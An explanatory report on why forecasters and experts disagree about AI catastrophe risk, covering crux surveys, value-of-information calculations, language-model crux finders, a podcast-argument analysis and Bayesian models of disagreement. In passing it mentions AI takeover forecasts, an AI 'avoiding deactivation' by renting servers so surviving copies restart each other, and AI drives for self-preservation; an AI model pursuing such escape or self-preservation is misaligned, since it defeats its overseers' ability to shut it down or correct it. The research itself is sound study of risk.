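Apart from questions about opinions, the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and about AI visibly seeking power, for example by swinging an election. The concerned group cared about alignment research and war between major powers. Several questions common in public debate had a value of information (VOI) of zero for the median person in both camps, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before companies deploy AI.

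A question can have zero VOI on average even if one unlikely answer would change a forecast a lot. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but gave this only about a 0.25% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. They are useful as warnings, but waiting for one is a poor way to settle the disagreement because both sides think it probably won't happen.

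Faster economic growth would be informative over a longer period, although people disagree about what it would mean. The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. Across both camps, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

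### The same harms on different dates

Rosenberg and colleagues found their strongest evidence for a third explanation, that the camps expect different things in the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the groups gave very different years by which AI will have displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with a median of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

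The sceptics gave several reasons why AI could be so capable without taking over. A long tail of important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and robots might lag far behind software. Society might choose not to use the technology widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that developers will have built powerful AI by 2100 but it won't be widely used, while the median concerned participant gave 4%.

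The camps came closest when the question covered more harms and a longer period. Besides the various routes to extinction, the wider set of harms included a halving of the human population and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| Chance that AI causes at least one of these harms | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
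| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' three figures add up to about 40%, more than the 30% they gave for the full millennium. This can happen because medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole. With either total, the camps nearly agree on whether AI will do great harm and disagree mostly on when.

The two groups may agree less than their totals suggest. A 20% chance of disaster between 2200 and 3023 could reflect a specific fear about AI, or just an unwillingness to rule anything out over eight centuries. The groups also disagree about timing, which governments have to act on. Asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of people before 2100, the concerned group gave a median probability of 32% and the sceptics 1%.

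Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to their fourth explanation, differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived, and gave such arguments more weight. No single event by 2030 would test either starting point, which helps explain why the search found no decisive crux.

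### How far the result can carry

The institute recruited people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap reflects the study's design, not the views of experts in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned group. The institute chose the sceptics partly for their clear reasoning and willingness to collaborate. Each group had only eleven people, so many of the cruxes could have ranked differently by chance.

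Participants considered one crux at a time, so they gave no forecasts for combinations of events. If evaluators found dangerous abilities and a major government ignored them, a sceptic's forecast might change much more than either event alone would suggest. An analyst also can't add up the value of several cruxes, because some of them provide the same information.

A conditional forecast can also reflect either what an event would cause or what it would indicate about the world. A participant might say that catastrophe is more likely if the United States passes strict AI rules, without thinking that the rules do harm, because their passage would suggest that something alarming had happened first. Most participants seem to have treated cruxes as indications of this kind. The question about dangerous abilities split the concerned group for a related reason. Some thought that finding such abilities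 would mean catastrophe was closer, and others thought it would mean the tests were working.

Readers of the report also complained about the definitions. One asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers who truly served their interests, or if they gradually enhanced themselves into something like AI. Another could not tell how hard it would be for an AI to "avoid deactivation". Renting servers from several companies, so that surviving copies can restart the others, is much easier than hiding inside a secure computing cluster. Yael and Blake may have pictured different tasks, so part of their disagreement about the crux may come from reading the question differently.

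One reader largely shared the concerned group's views but thought human extinction about one-fifth as likely as other extremely bad outcomes from AI, so that reader's answer to the ultimate question could look like a moderate sceptic's. Carlsmith counts disempowerment as a catastrophe and this study does not, so its results probably don't show a good deal of the agreement and disagreement about disempowerment.

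### Assuming a test result

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a different kind of crux in a pilot survey. They asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters for forecasts conditional on AI reaching certain scores or abilities by 2027. The first ultimate question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

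Without any conditions, the experts' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If AI did better than human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. Neither group would have learned much from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of roughly day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027.

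METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement. The numbers support this only if AI succeeds. Suppose one expert and one superforecaster hold exactly the median views and both give AI a 30% chance of succeeding. Each person's current forecast must equal the probability-weighted average of their forecasts after success and after failure, so failure would have to move the expert to 19.8% and the superforecaster to 3.7%. The gap between them would be 2.5 points after success and 16 after failure, and the expected gap would still be 12. A group's medians need not obey this rule, and it seems odd for an expert to be almost unmoved by AI's failure, so the individual answers would be more informative than the medians.

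Success would still be informative, since it would change the superforecasters' forecasts substantially. METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic is about twice the historical rate. That is short of the threefold acceleration in the survey, but closer to it than most of the superforecasters probably expected.

The second part of the pilot covered four extreme events, including world energy use halving or doubling in one year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close this gap. The two groups raised their estimates by similar factors, so the superforecasters' estimates remained small.

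The experts and superforecasters disagreed less about whether AI could speed up its own development than about what would follow. Karger and colleagues found something similar among economists. Part of the gap in the pilot may still come from how the two groups interpreted the question, since the experts mostly assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this.

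### Conditional trees

A conditional tree allows for cruxes that depend on each other. Forecasters start with one question, choose different follow-up questions for each answer, and make a new forecast at every branch. The Forecasting Research Institute has run such a project with AI experts, and Rosenberg and colleagues considered cruxes from that project.

The VOI of a tree is easy to calculate because it is the sum of the VOIs of its questions, each weighted by the chance of reaching that question. The concerned forecaster, who starts at 25%, moves to 29.7% if the first crux doesn't happen, which has an 80% chance. Suppose a second crux in that branch has an even chance of moving the forecast to 45% or to 14.4%. Its VOI within the branch is 0.0253, so it adds 80% of that, or 0.0202, to the first crux's 0.0127. Together the two questions provide about 13% of the maximum VOI, compared with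 5% for the first alone.

The second question might be pointless in the other branch, where the forecast has already dropped to 6.2%. A flat list of cruxes can't show that a question matters in only some branches. The drawback of a tree is the number of forecasts it requires. With three levels of yes-or-no questions, each person has to give seven probabilities for the cruxes and eight for the final outcome, and people may give little thought to the deepest branches because they describe unlikely worlds.

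The rule about pairs also holds for trees. If two people gave every branch the same probability, their expected gap would stay the same, however many questions the tree contained. A tree can help a pair only by finding an event whose probability they disagree about, which may be an event that matters only after another has happened.

### Language models as crux finders

People took eight weeks to produce the 2023 cruxes, so researchers have begun to test whether language models can suggest good ones. Dai and colleagues gave eight models 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on public events. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed one crux that should resolve within a given 30-day period. Another model determined whether and when the crux had resolved. The researchers then compared the question's average market price in the 24 hours before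 the crux resolved with the average in the 24 hours after.

VOI depends on what would have happened under both answers, and history provides only one. Dai and colleagues get round this by scoring each price change from p to p′ as

p′ log (p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log [ (1 − p′) / (1 − p) ].

For the concerned forecaster, a move from 25% to 6.2% scores 0.0536 and a move from 25% to 29.7% scores 0.0025. These moves have probabilities of 20% and 80%, so the weighted average score is 0.0127, the VOI in the table. One score is a poor estimate of a crux's VOI, but the average over many cruxes estimates the average VOI of the questions a model proposes.

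The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Picking a moment in the 30 days at random would have scored 0.007, and picking the moment of greatest movement with hindsight would have scored 0.129. Only the three strongest models clearly beat the random choice. Scores had a 0.90 correlation with general ability, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. Dai and colleagues could not include the newest models because the test only works with events that happened after a model's training ended.

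Small differences in wording could change a crux's score a lot. After the theft of jewels from the Louvre, one market was on whether any would be returned by the end of December. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would both arrest and charge one. Police arrested two suspects on 25 October, and the price moved sharply. When prosecutors filed charges four days later, the price already reflected the arrests. The first crux scored 0.135 bits and the second 0.002.

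Another way to find a model's cruxes is to run it many times. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) define a crux as a factual question on which separate runs of the same model disagree, and which could have changed their conclusions. They asked models to name the cruxes of a forecast in advance, then generated many forecasts of the same event, compared them in pairs and extracted the questions on which each pair differed.

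Reber and colleagues compared the two lists by grouping cruxes that meant the same thing and counting the groups that contained cruxes from both. For 59 college basketball games, 13.4% of the groups did, compared with 39.2% expected if the labels were shuffled at random. For example, the model named free throws in advance as a possible deciding factor in one game, but its forecasts differed over whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the shortfall by only about a third, so vague wording was not the main reason for the mismatch. The result held for four families of models, and for 15 events on Metaculus the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%.

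Most of the models in these tests were small. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally, regardless of how much it would have moved the forecast, so a model that named the two most important cruxes and missed twenty trivial ones would have scored poorly. CruxBench measures how far a crux moves a market, but not whether it explains anyone's reasoning.

Neither test measures VOD, because a market gives one price, not a separate forecast for each camp. Comparing forecasts in pairs would suit two camps better than asking for cruxes in advance, as the 2023 project largely did. Its participants wrote down their reasons at length, so a language model could compare the reasons in each of the 121 pairs and list the facts in dispute. Forecasters would still have to estimate how likely each fact is and how much it would change their forecasts. The facts that divide Yael from Blake may also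 concern the 2040s, in which case no test in 2030 could settle them.

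## Sorting the premises in public arguments

The cruxes in the 2023 project came from people who spent eight weeks explaining their views to each other. Most people who argue about AI in public never do that, but many give long interviews, in which they usually give reasons for their conclusions. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze such interviews and find the statements on which optimists and pessimists conflict. They first posted the study in December 2025 and revised it heavily in September 2026. The figures below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

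### From an interview to a list of premises

The interviews come from the podcast of Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who talks to researchers, executives and public figures, usually for two or three hours. Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, carry out each step separately. A third model compares their work and makes the final decision.

The models summarise what a guest said about a subject and turn the summary into reasoning chains. A chain is a conclusion and the premises that support it, typically about five. Each premise gets one of five labels:

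- factual: something is or was the case
- forecast: something will happen, with no cause given
- causal: one thing produces, prevents or changes another
- definitional: what a term covers
- evaluative: something is good or bad

Guests leave many premises unstated, so the models also add any that the conclusion needs to follow. This assumes that the guest was trying to be coherent, though not necessarily sincere.

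The models found 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, sorted them by topic and marked each as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,182 pairs, after excluding 40 in which both conclusions came from the same person.

For each pair, the models checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. Removing the pairs where this was possible left 7,526. The models then looked for premises that could not both be true and found 19,499 conflicts in 7,477 of the pairs. Finally, they separated root conflicts from derived ones. A conflict is derived if it would disappear once the two speakers settled some other conflict. A pair can have several root conflicts.

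### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The study's main example pairs Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the interview, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the same two people to show how far apart experts are. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and LeCun puts it at effectively zero. The models found seven conflicts between them:

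| LeCun | Yampolskiy | Label | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will arrive gradually | AI will keep improving, modify itself and meet malevolent people | Forecast | Root |
| Good AI systems can be used against rogue ones | An existential disaster allows no second chance | Causal | Root |
| New technologies have always led to countermeasures | An existential disaster allows no second chance | Factual | Root |
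| Developers can add guardrails at each stage | Permanent safety needs software with no bugs for a century or more | Causal | Derived from the first |
| Developers can build in obedience to humans | Verification can never reach complete certainty | Factual | Derived from the first |
| Making AI better makes it more controllable | AI that modifies itself can keep code where no guarantee applies | Causal | Derived from the first |
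| Jet engines became safe through decades of refinement | Permanent control is like a perpetual motion machine | Causal | Derived from the first |

This is a useful summary of two long conversations, and it gives researchers more to work on than "LeCun is an optimist". But some of the sorting is doubtful. The second and third roots depend on the same premise of Yampolskiy's, about whether an AI disaster would allow a second chance. If the two men agreed on that, both conflicts would probably disappear, so the study's own test suggests they have a single root. Not all the derived conflicts follow from the first root. Yampolskiy could accept that superintelligence will arrive gradually and still think nobody can verify its obedience.

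Even the conclusions may be compatible. LeCun concludes that the risks are overstated and manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Most people believe both things about air travel. The two men may disagree about how much safety is enough, which depends partly on what "control" means and partly on values. None of the seven conflicts concerns either one, and a conflict over values could not have appeared because neither chain contains a premise about values.

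An earlier version of the study analysed the same two interviews and got a different result. LeCun's chain had 12 premises instead of 15, and Yampolskiy's had 31 instead of 8. That version allowed only one root per pair, and the models chose the conflict between LeCun's claim that developers can control AI through design and Yampolskiy's claim that controlling superintelligence is impossible. They labelled this conflict factual. Nobody has yet tried to control a superintelligence, so the label seems to come from the present tense. If Yampolskiy had said that control "will be" impossible, the same belief would have been a forecast.

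### What the roots consist of

Some kinds of premise are more common than others, so a raw count of labels would mislead. Truong and colleagues therefore compare each type's share of the conflicts with its share of all the premises in the two chains, averaged over the pairs. LeCun and Yampolskiy have 23 premises between them, 12 of them factual, so their base rate for facts is 52%. One of their three root conflicts is factual, so the observed share is 33%.

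For all the pairs on existential risk, the results are:

| Premise type | Share of root conflicts | Base rate | Difference in points | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.7% | +11.5 | +6.4 to +16.9 |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 | +11.1 to +19.0 |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 | −23.5 to −15.6 |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 | −7.9 to −2.7 |
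| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% | −1.5 | −3.9 to +1.5 |

The intervals apply to the difference from the base rate, not to the shares themselves. They are wide for a study with thousands of pairs because the pairs reuse the same 193 conclusions. Truong and colleagues allowed for this by redrawing the optimistic and pessimistic conclusions at random 2,000 times and recalculating the differences. Treating the pairs as independent would have given an interval of +10.6 to +12.4 for causal premises, which is far too narrow.

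Optimists and pessimists thus seem to disagree mostly about how AI works and what it will do, and less about present facts or values. This broadly matches the adversarial collaboration, whose camps disagreed little about the next few years and much more about the long run.

Truong and colleagues also grouped the arguments by the mechanism each describes, and matched the two sides' mechanisms to a few questions, including how quickly decisive capabilities could emerge, whether developers can engineer an AI's motives and keep it under control, and whether the danger comes from AI itself or from the people who use it. On motives and control, the most common pessimistic argument is that a very capable system with the wrong goals would displace humanity (14 chains). The most common optimistic argument is that people want to dominate because of natural selection, which AI did not go through (6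 chains).

The optimists have less of a shared case than these pairings suggest. Of the catalogue's 12 optimistic mechanisms for the second question, half come from only one guest each. Some also contradict each other. For example, four guests expect people to be able to oversee AI and shut it down, while three expect advanced AI to be curious about people or indifferent to them, which matters only if people are no longer in charge. The method never pairs optimists with each other, so it can't show whether they disagree over the same premises as often as they do with pessimists. If they do, those premises explain less about why the two sides reach opposite conclusions.

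### Jobs and companionship

The study repeats the analysis for two other debates, one about employment and one about AI's effect on human relationships. The table gives each type's share of root conflicts, with its base rate in brackets.

| Premise type | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
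| Evaluative | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.7%) |
| Definitional | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Nearly half the root conflicts over jobs are about forecasts. In one pair, the economist Paul Krugman said that robots were not taking all our jobs, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee expected displacement to be modest for five years and then to grow quickly. Truong and colleagues consider the jobs debate the easiest of the three to resolve, because measurement can settle part of it and more will become clear over time.

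Some pairs in the debate don't fit that description. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected automation to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would spread without government help and about what society owes the people who lose out. The second disagreement is about values, so two of their four root premises are evaluative.

Values matter more in the debate about relationships with chatbots. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion-chatbot company Replika, cited a finding that 80% of conversations with the chatbot make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute any such figure but thought contact with real people was worth more, a disagreement that more data about users' moods would not settle.

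Still, the evidence that this debate is unusually about values is weak. The debate contains only 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions that conflict with each other. The share of evaluative roots is 4 points above its base rate, with an interval from −8.8 to +17.2. Guests mention values more often when they talk about relationships, but the data don't show that they conflict over values more often than those mentions would predict.

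One person could hold both conclusions without contradiction in 63% of the pairs of arguments about jobs and 74% of those about relationships, compared with 18% for existential risk. Optimists and pessimists about jobs are often talking about different workers, periods or effects.

### Problems with the base rate

The base rate shows what to expect if conflicts fell on premises at random. But a conflict involves two premises, and when they are of different types, its label depends on a rule that the base rate leaves out.

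Truong and colleagues publish six pairs with all their premises. In these pairs, a factual premise conflicts with a single premise of another type five times, and four of those conflicts received a label other than "factual". For example, the conflict between LeCun's causal claim about good AI systems and Yampolskiy's factual claim about second chances was labeled causal.

This could account for much of the apparent shortage of factual conflicts. On existential risk, 38.6% of premises are factual. If conflicts paired premises at random, both would be factual 15% of the time (0.386²) and exactly one would be factual 47% of the time. If a fifth of the mixed conflicts counted as factual, the expected share of factual conflicts would be about 24%, not 38.6%. The observed 19.0% would then be 5 points too low instead of 20. The one-fifth figure is unreliable because it comes from six pairs chosen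 as illustrations, and conflicts don't pair premises at random. Truong and colleagues could calculate a better base rate from all their pairs.

### Who decided that these people disagree

LeCun and Yampolskiy each spoke to Fridman alone, and the method brought their statements together afterwards. If they had debated each other, one of them might have conceded a point or explained that he meant something else. The interviews also took place at different times. Dalio appeared in episode 54 and Altman in episode 367, so some statements about the present that seem to conflict may describe different periods.

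Inferred premises are a particular problem when measuring conflicts over values. In the earlier version of the study, the models had added more than 90% of the evaluative premises. Yampolskiy's chain contained five, such as the premise that the destruction of humanity is bad. A model asked to fill a gap in someone's reasoning will probably choose the least controversial premise that works, and uncontroversial premises seldom conflict. The low share of conflicts over values may therefore be partly a result of the method.

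The evaluative label also covers disputes about whether a kind of evidence or probability estimate justifies belief, which most people wouldn't call disputes about values. The five types have no other place for them, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. This gap matters because such disputes are prominent in the debate. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed arguments for existential risk as untestable, while the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a specific way in which an AI could escape. The models classified the roots of their disagreement as one factual conflict and one causal conflict, although the two men were largely arguing about what should count as a serious argument.

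Two people reviewed 200 of the reasoning chains, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196. This is good evidence that the chains are faithful to the summaries, but the published check doesn't cover the later steps, in which models decided which premises conflict, what type each conflict is and which conflicts are roots. For these steps, the study reports only how often the models agreed. On existential risk, both working models found the same conflict 74% of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. Both matched the final decision about roots 72.5% of the time. If these rates were independent, the two models would agree at all three steps for fewer than half the conflicts.

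Models that agree can also share a bias, and there is reason to suspect one here. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023), in *Decoding cultural conflicts*, showed 95 people a short argument between two managers about opening a daycare centre at work. When the managers argued about consequences, readers attributed the disagreement far more to causal beliefs than to moral ones (4.08 to 2.15 on a five-point scale). When the managers argued about fairness and duty, readers still blamed causal beliefs almost as much as moral ones (3.26 to 3.54). Truong and colleagues report that in earlier tests language models diagnosed such disagreements nearly as well as people did, but tended to attribute too much to causal beliefs. Causal premises are the largest category in their own results on existential risk.

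### Why definitions look unimportant

Definitions make up only 4% of the root conflicts on existential risk, yet small changes in wording moved the survey answers described earlier by decades. Both results can be right, because the podcast study counts conflicting statements, while a survey experiment measures how far an answer moves when the question changes.

Grace's survey shows the difference most clearly. It randomly assigned respondents to a task group or an occupation group, so two people from different groups would, on average, have no more conflicting premises than two people from the same group. The groups' answers were still 69 years apart.

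Counting conflicts also gives each one the same weight. Nora and Karl conflict on three premises, so counting attributes a third of their disagreement to each premise, but the definition accounted on average for only 21% of their gap in months. Nobody can calculate these shares for podcast guests, since most of them never gave a number.

The method also removes many disagreements about meaning before it starts counting. If two guests use "AGI" for different things, their conclusions may be compatible, and the method then drops the pair at the first step. If the pair stays in, the models will often record a different kind of conflict. For example, if one guest says that AGI is decades away, the other says that it is close, and neither defines it, the models record a conflict between forecasts. The models can record a definitional conflict only when guests state their definitions or the models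 reconstruct them. Definitions make up 5.5% of the premises on existential risk, so few can conflict.

The finding on definitions also changed between versions. In the earlier version, definitional conflicts were much more common among the roots than their base rate would predict. In the revision, they are slightly less common than the base rate would predict, and the interval for the difference includes zero.

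### Tools and agents

Field surveyed experts about the premises directly, asking them to rate on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed with nine common objections and beliefs. A language model had found these in 42 interviews with AI researchers. Everyone saw the same definition of AGI, an AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Using a single definition removes one source of disagreement, although the answers might have been different under another.

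Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Their beliefs tended to cluster into two sets. One set was that future AI will be a tool without its own goals, that people can always turn it off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other was that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The podcast study used a quite different method and found nearly the same dispute, over whether developers can engineer an AI's motives and control it.

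Beliefs can be correlated without dividing people into two camps, though Field calls the two sets distinct worldviews. In the survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both. Someone can reasonably think a risk is exaggerated and still worth attention, but that combination fits neither worldview.

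The survey's other main finding is that many respondents did not know the AI safety literature, and those who did worried more. One term it asked about was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which understates the number.) Of the respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

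Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from rejecting them. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation also doesn't show which came first, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety.

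The comparison between professions is weaker still. Most of the safety researchers came through the fellowship at which Field carried out the project. The published career percentages fit a total of 86 people, eight of them safety researchers, rather than 111. The safety researchers' average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. People already interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to reply.

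The survey included a small experiment relevant to the role of knowledge. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the news article. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

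## Whether new information closes the gap

New evidence can settle a disagreement only if missing evidence caused it. Field's respondents barely changed their views after spending a few minutes on a text, but people who disagree about AI often expect better evidence to have a larger effect, whether it comes from the next model, the next benchmark or AI companies' private information. Mathematicians and economists have worked out when information should bring people's views closer together, and how to tell whether a lack of it kept them apart.

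### What Aumann's theorem requires

The best-known argument that informed people ought to agree is Aumann's (1976) proof in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

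Suppose Nora and Karl start out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. Nora gets heads and Karl gets tails, so she gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads and he gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), conclude that someone's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

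Two forecasters can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, one of four tickets, numbered 1 to 4, is drawn at random, and Nora and Karl each give the probability that it is 1 or 4. Nora learns only whether the number is below 3, and Karl learns only whether it is 4. The ticket is 1, so Nora knows it is 1 or 2 and says 1/2, while Karl knows it is 1, 2 or 3 and says 1/3. Each could have predicted the other's answer, but they still differ because Karl can't be sure that Nora knows his answer.

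Once Karl has said 1/3 aloud, they both know that the ticket isn't 4, and both know that the other knows. Nora had already ruled out 4, so she repeats 1/2. If the ticket were 3, she would now say zero. Karl can therefore infer from her unchanged answer that the ticket is 1 or 2, and he moves to 1/2 as well. Aumann's result implies that people who keep restating their estimates in this way, and treat each restatement as evidence, will end up agreeing.

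AI forecasters don't meet these conditions. The theorem concerns a single event, but people who give probabilities of "AGI" or "catastrophe" often have different events in mind. It also assumes a common prior, an idea from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration started from different assumptions about how suddenly the world changes, and this difference doesn't seem to come from one side knowing a fact that the other didn't.

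Common knowledge also fails, because forecasters must trust each other's forecasts as well as publish their own. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's abilities may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Someone who attributes Yampolskiy's 99% estimate to temperament won't treat it as a summary of evidence. Some forecasters also don't know what others think. Karger and colleagues found that in the 2022 persuasion tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

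### When both sides accept the evidence

Two people who agree about what the evidence means can still move further apart, as with the priors of 10% and 50% earlier, and stronger evidence can separate them much more. Take a sceptic who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance and a concerned forecaster who gives it 25%. By Bayes's rule,

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the risk is real) / P(evidence if it isn't).

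If a result is ten times as likely when the risk is real as when it is not, both forecasters multiply their odds by ten. The sceptic's odds go from 1/99 to 10/99, a probability of 9%, and the concerned forecaster's go from 1/3 to 10/3, a probability of 77%.

| Evidence | Sceptic | Concerned forecaster | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1% | 25% | 24 | 33 |
| One result ten times likelier if the risk is real | 9% | 77% | 68 | 33 |
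| Two such results | 50% | 97% | 47 | 33 |
| Three such results | 91% | 99.7% | 9 | 33 |
| One result ten times likelier if the risk isn't real | 0.1% | 3% | 3 | 33 |

The ratio between the two forecasters' odds never changes, because both multiply their odds by the same number. The gap in percentage points grows to a maximum of about 70, when the sceptic is at 15% and the concerned forecaster at 85%, and then shrinks as both approach certainty. The first strong warning would therefore make the public argument look more polarised, although nobody had reasoned badly. Their forecasts would become close only after at least two more such warnings.

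Neither forecaster should expect the gap to widen, however. Suppose the alarming result has a 50% chance of appearing if the risk is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. The concerned forecaster then gives it a 16% chance of appearing, and the sceptic gives it 5%. If it doesn't appear, their forecasts of the risk drop to 15% and 0.5%, which are 14 points apart. Weighing both outcomes by these probabilities, the concerned forecaster expects a gap of 23 points and the sceptic expects one of 17. The gap will most likely narrow slowly as years pass without the alarming result, with a small chance that it suddenly jumps to 68 points.

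### When they read it differently

The table assumes that both people agree on the factor of ten. Suppose instead that an AI company publishes ten favourable safety reports in a row. The sceptic thinks each report is twice as likely if the systems are safe, and so halves the odds of catastrophe ten times, ending at 0.001%. The concerned forecaster thinks the company would publish only good news whether or not the systems are safe, so the forecast stays at 25%. The ratio of their odds rises from 33 to about 34,000. If they had both started at 25%, the same ten reports would have created a disagreement.

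Economists have shown that disagreement can survive unlimited data. People who know exactly how signals relate to the truth will eventually agree if they see enough of them. But *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2008) proves that a vanishingly small uncertainty about that relation can leave people in substantial disagreement even after infinitely many signals. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) models people who disagree about how biased a public source is. In some cases in the model, longer exposure to the source moves their opinions further from each other and from the truth.

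Disagreement may also persist because the data don't cover enough of the disputed question. In a model by Loh and Phelan (2018), two people with different priors see identical, unambiguous data that have fewer dimensions than the question they are trying to answer. They can disagree forever, and more strongly as they see more data. The recent acceleration of AI research could be such a case, since measurements of its total speed don't settle Tadepalli's doubt about whether AI or extra computing power for experiments is responsible. Someone who credits AI expects the acceleration to reinforce itself, while someone who credits computing power expects it to fade when spending levels off. More months of the same measurements would make the total more precise, but each person would still rely on their prior to divide it between the two causes. Data from a period when computing power stopped growing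 would be far more informative.

### Watching disagreement as the date approaches

Economists can tell whether forecasters differ in their information or in their priors by following forecasts of one fixed number as its date approaches. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, used a monthly survey of an average of 26 professional forecasters, covering American economic growth and inflation for each year from 1991 to 2008. Forecasts for each year began 24 months before it ended and continued until its last month.

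Private information about the current state of the economy loses value quickly, since less than a third of any current signal still matters two years later. If forecasters differed only in the information they had, they would agree about the distant future, because they would all predict the same long-run average. If they instead had different beliefs about that average, they would disagree most when the date was far off and little news had arrived. The table shows the average standard deviation across forecasters, in percentage points.

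| Months before the end of the year | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Different priors would produce this pattern. When Patton and Timmermann fitted a model containing both causes, the forecasters' beliefs about long-run growth had a standard deviation of 0.38 points, and they estimated that private signals contributed nothing to disagreement about growth. In forecasts of growth made a year or more ahead, a forecaster among the most optimistic third also had a 66% chance of being there again the following year, twice what would be expected at random.

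So the gap closed each year because the year being forecast arrived, and it opened again for the next one. Patton and Timmermann found no sign that the forecasters' beliefs converged over the 18 years. Disagreement about growth also rose in recessions, apparently because forecasters then relied less on current data and more on their long-run views. The method doesn't separate differences in priors from differences in models of the economy. Disagreement about inflation in the last few months of the year was also greater than either cause could explain.

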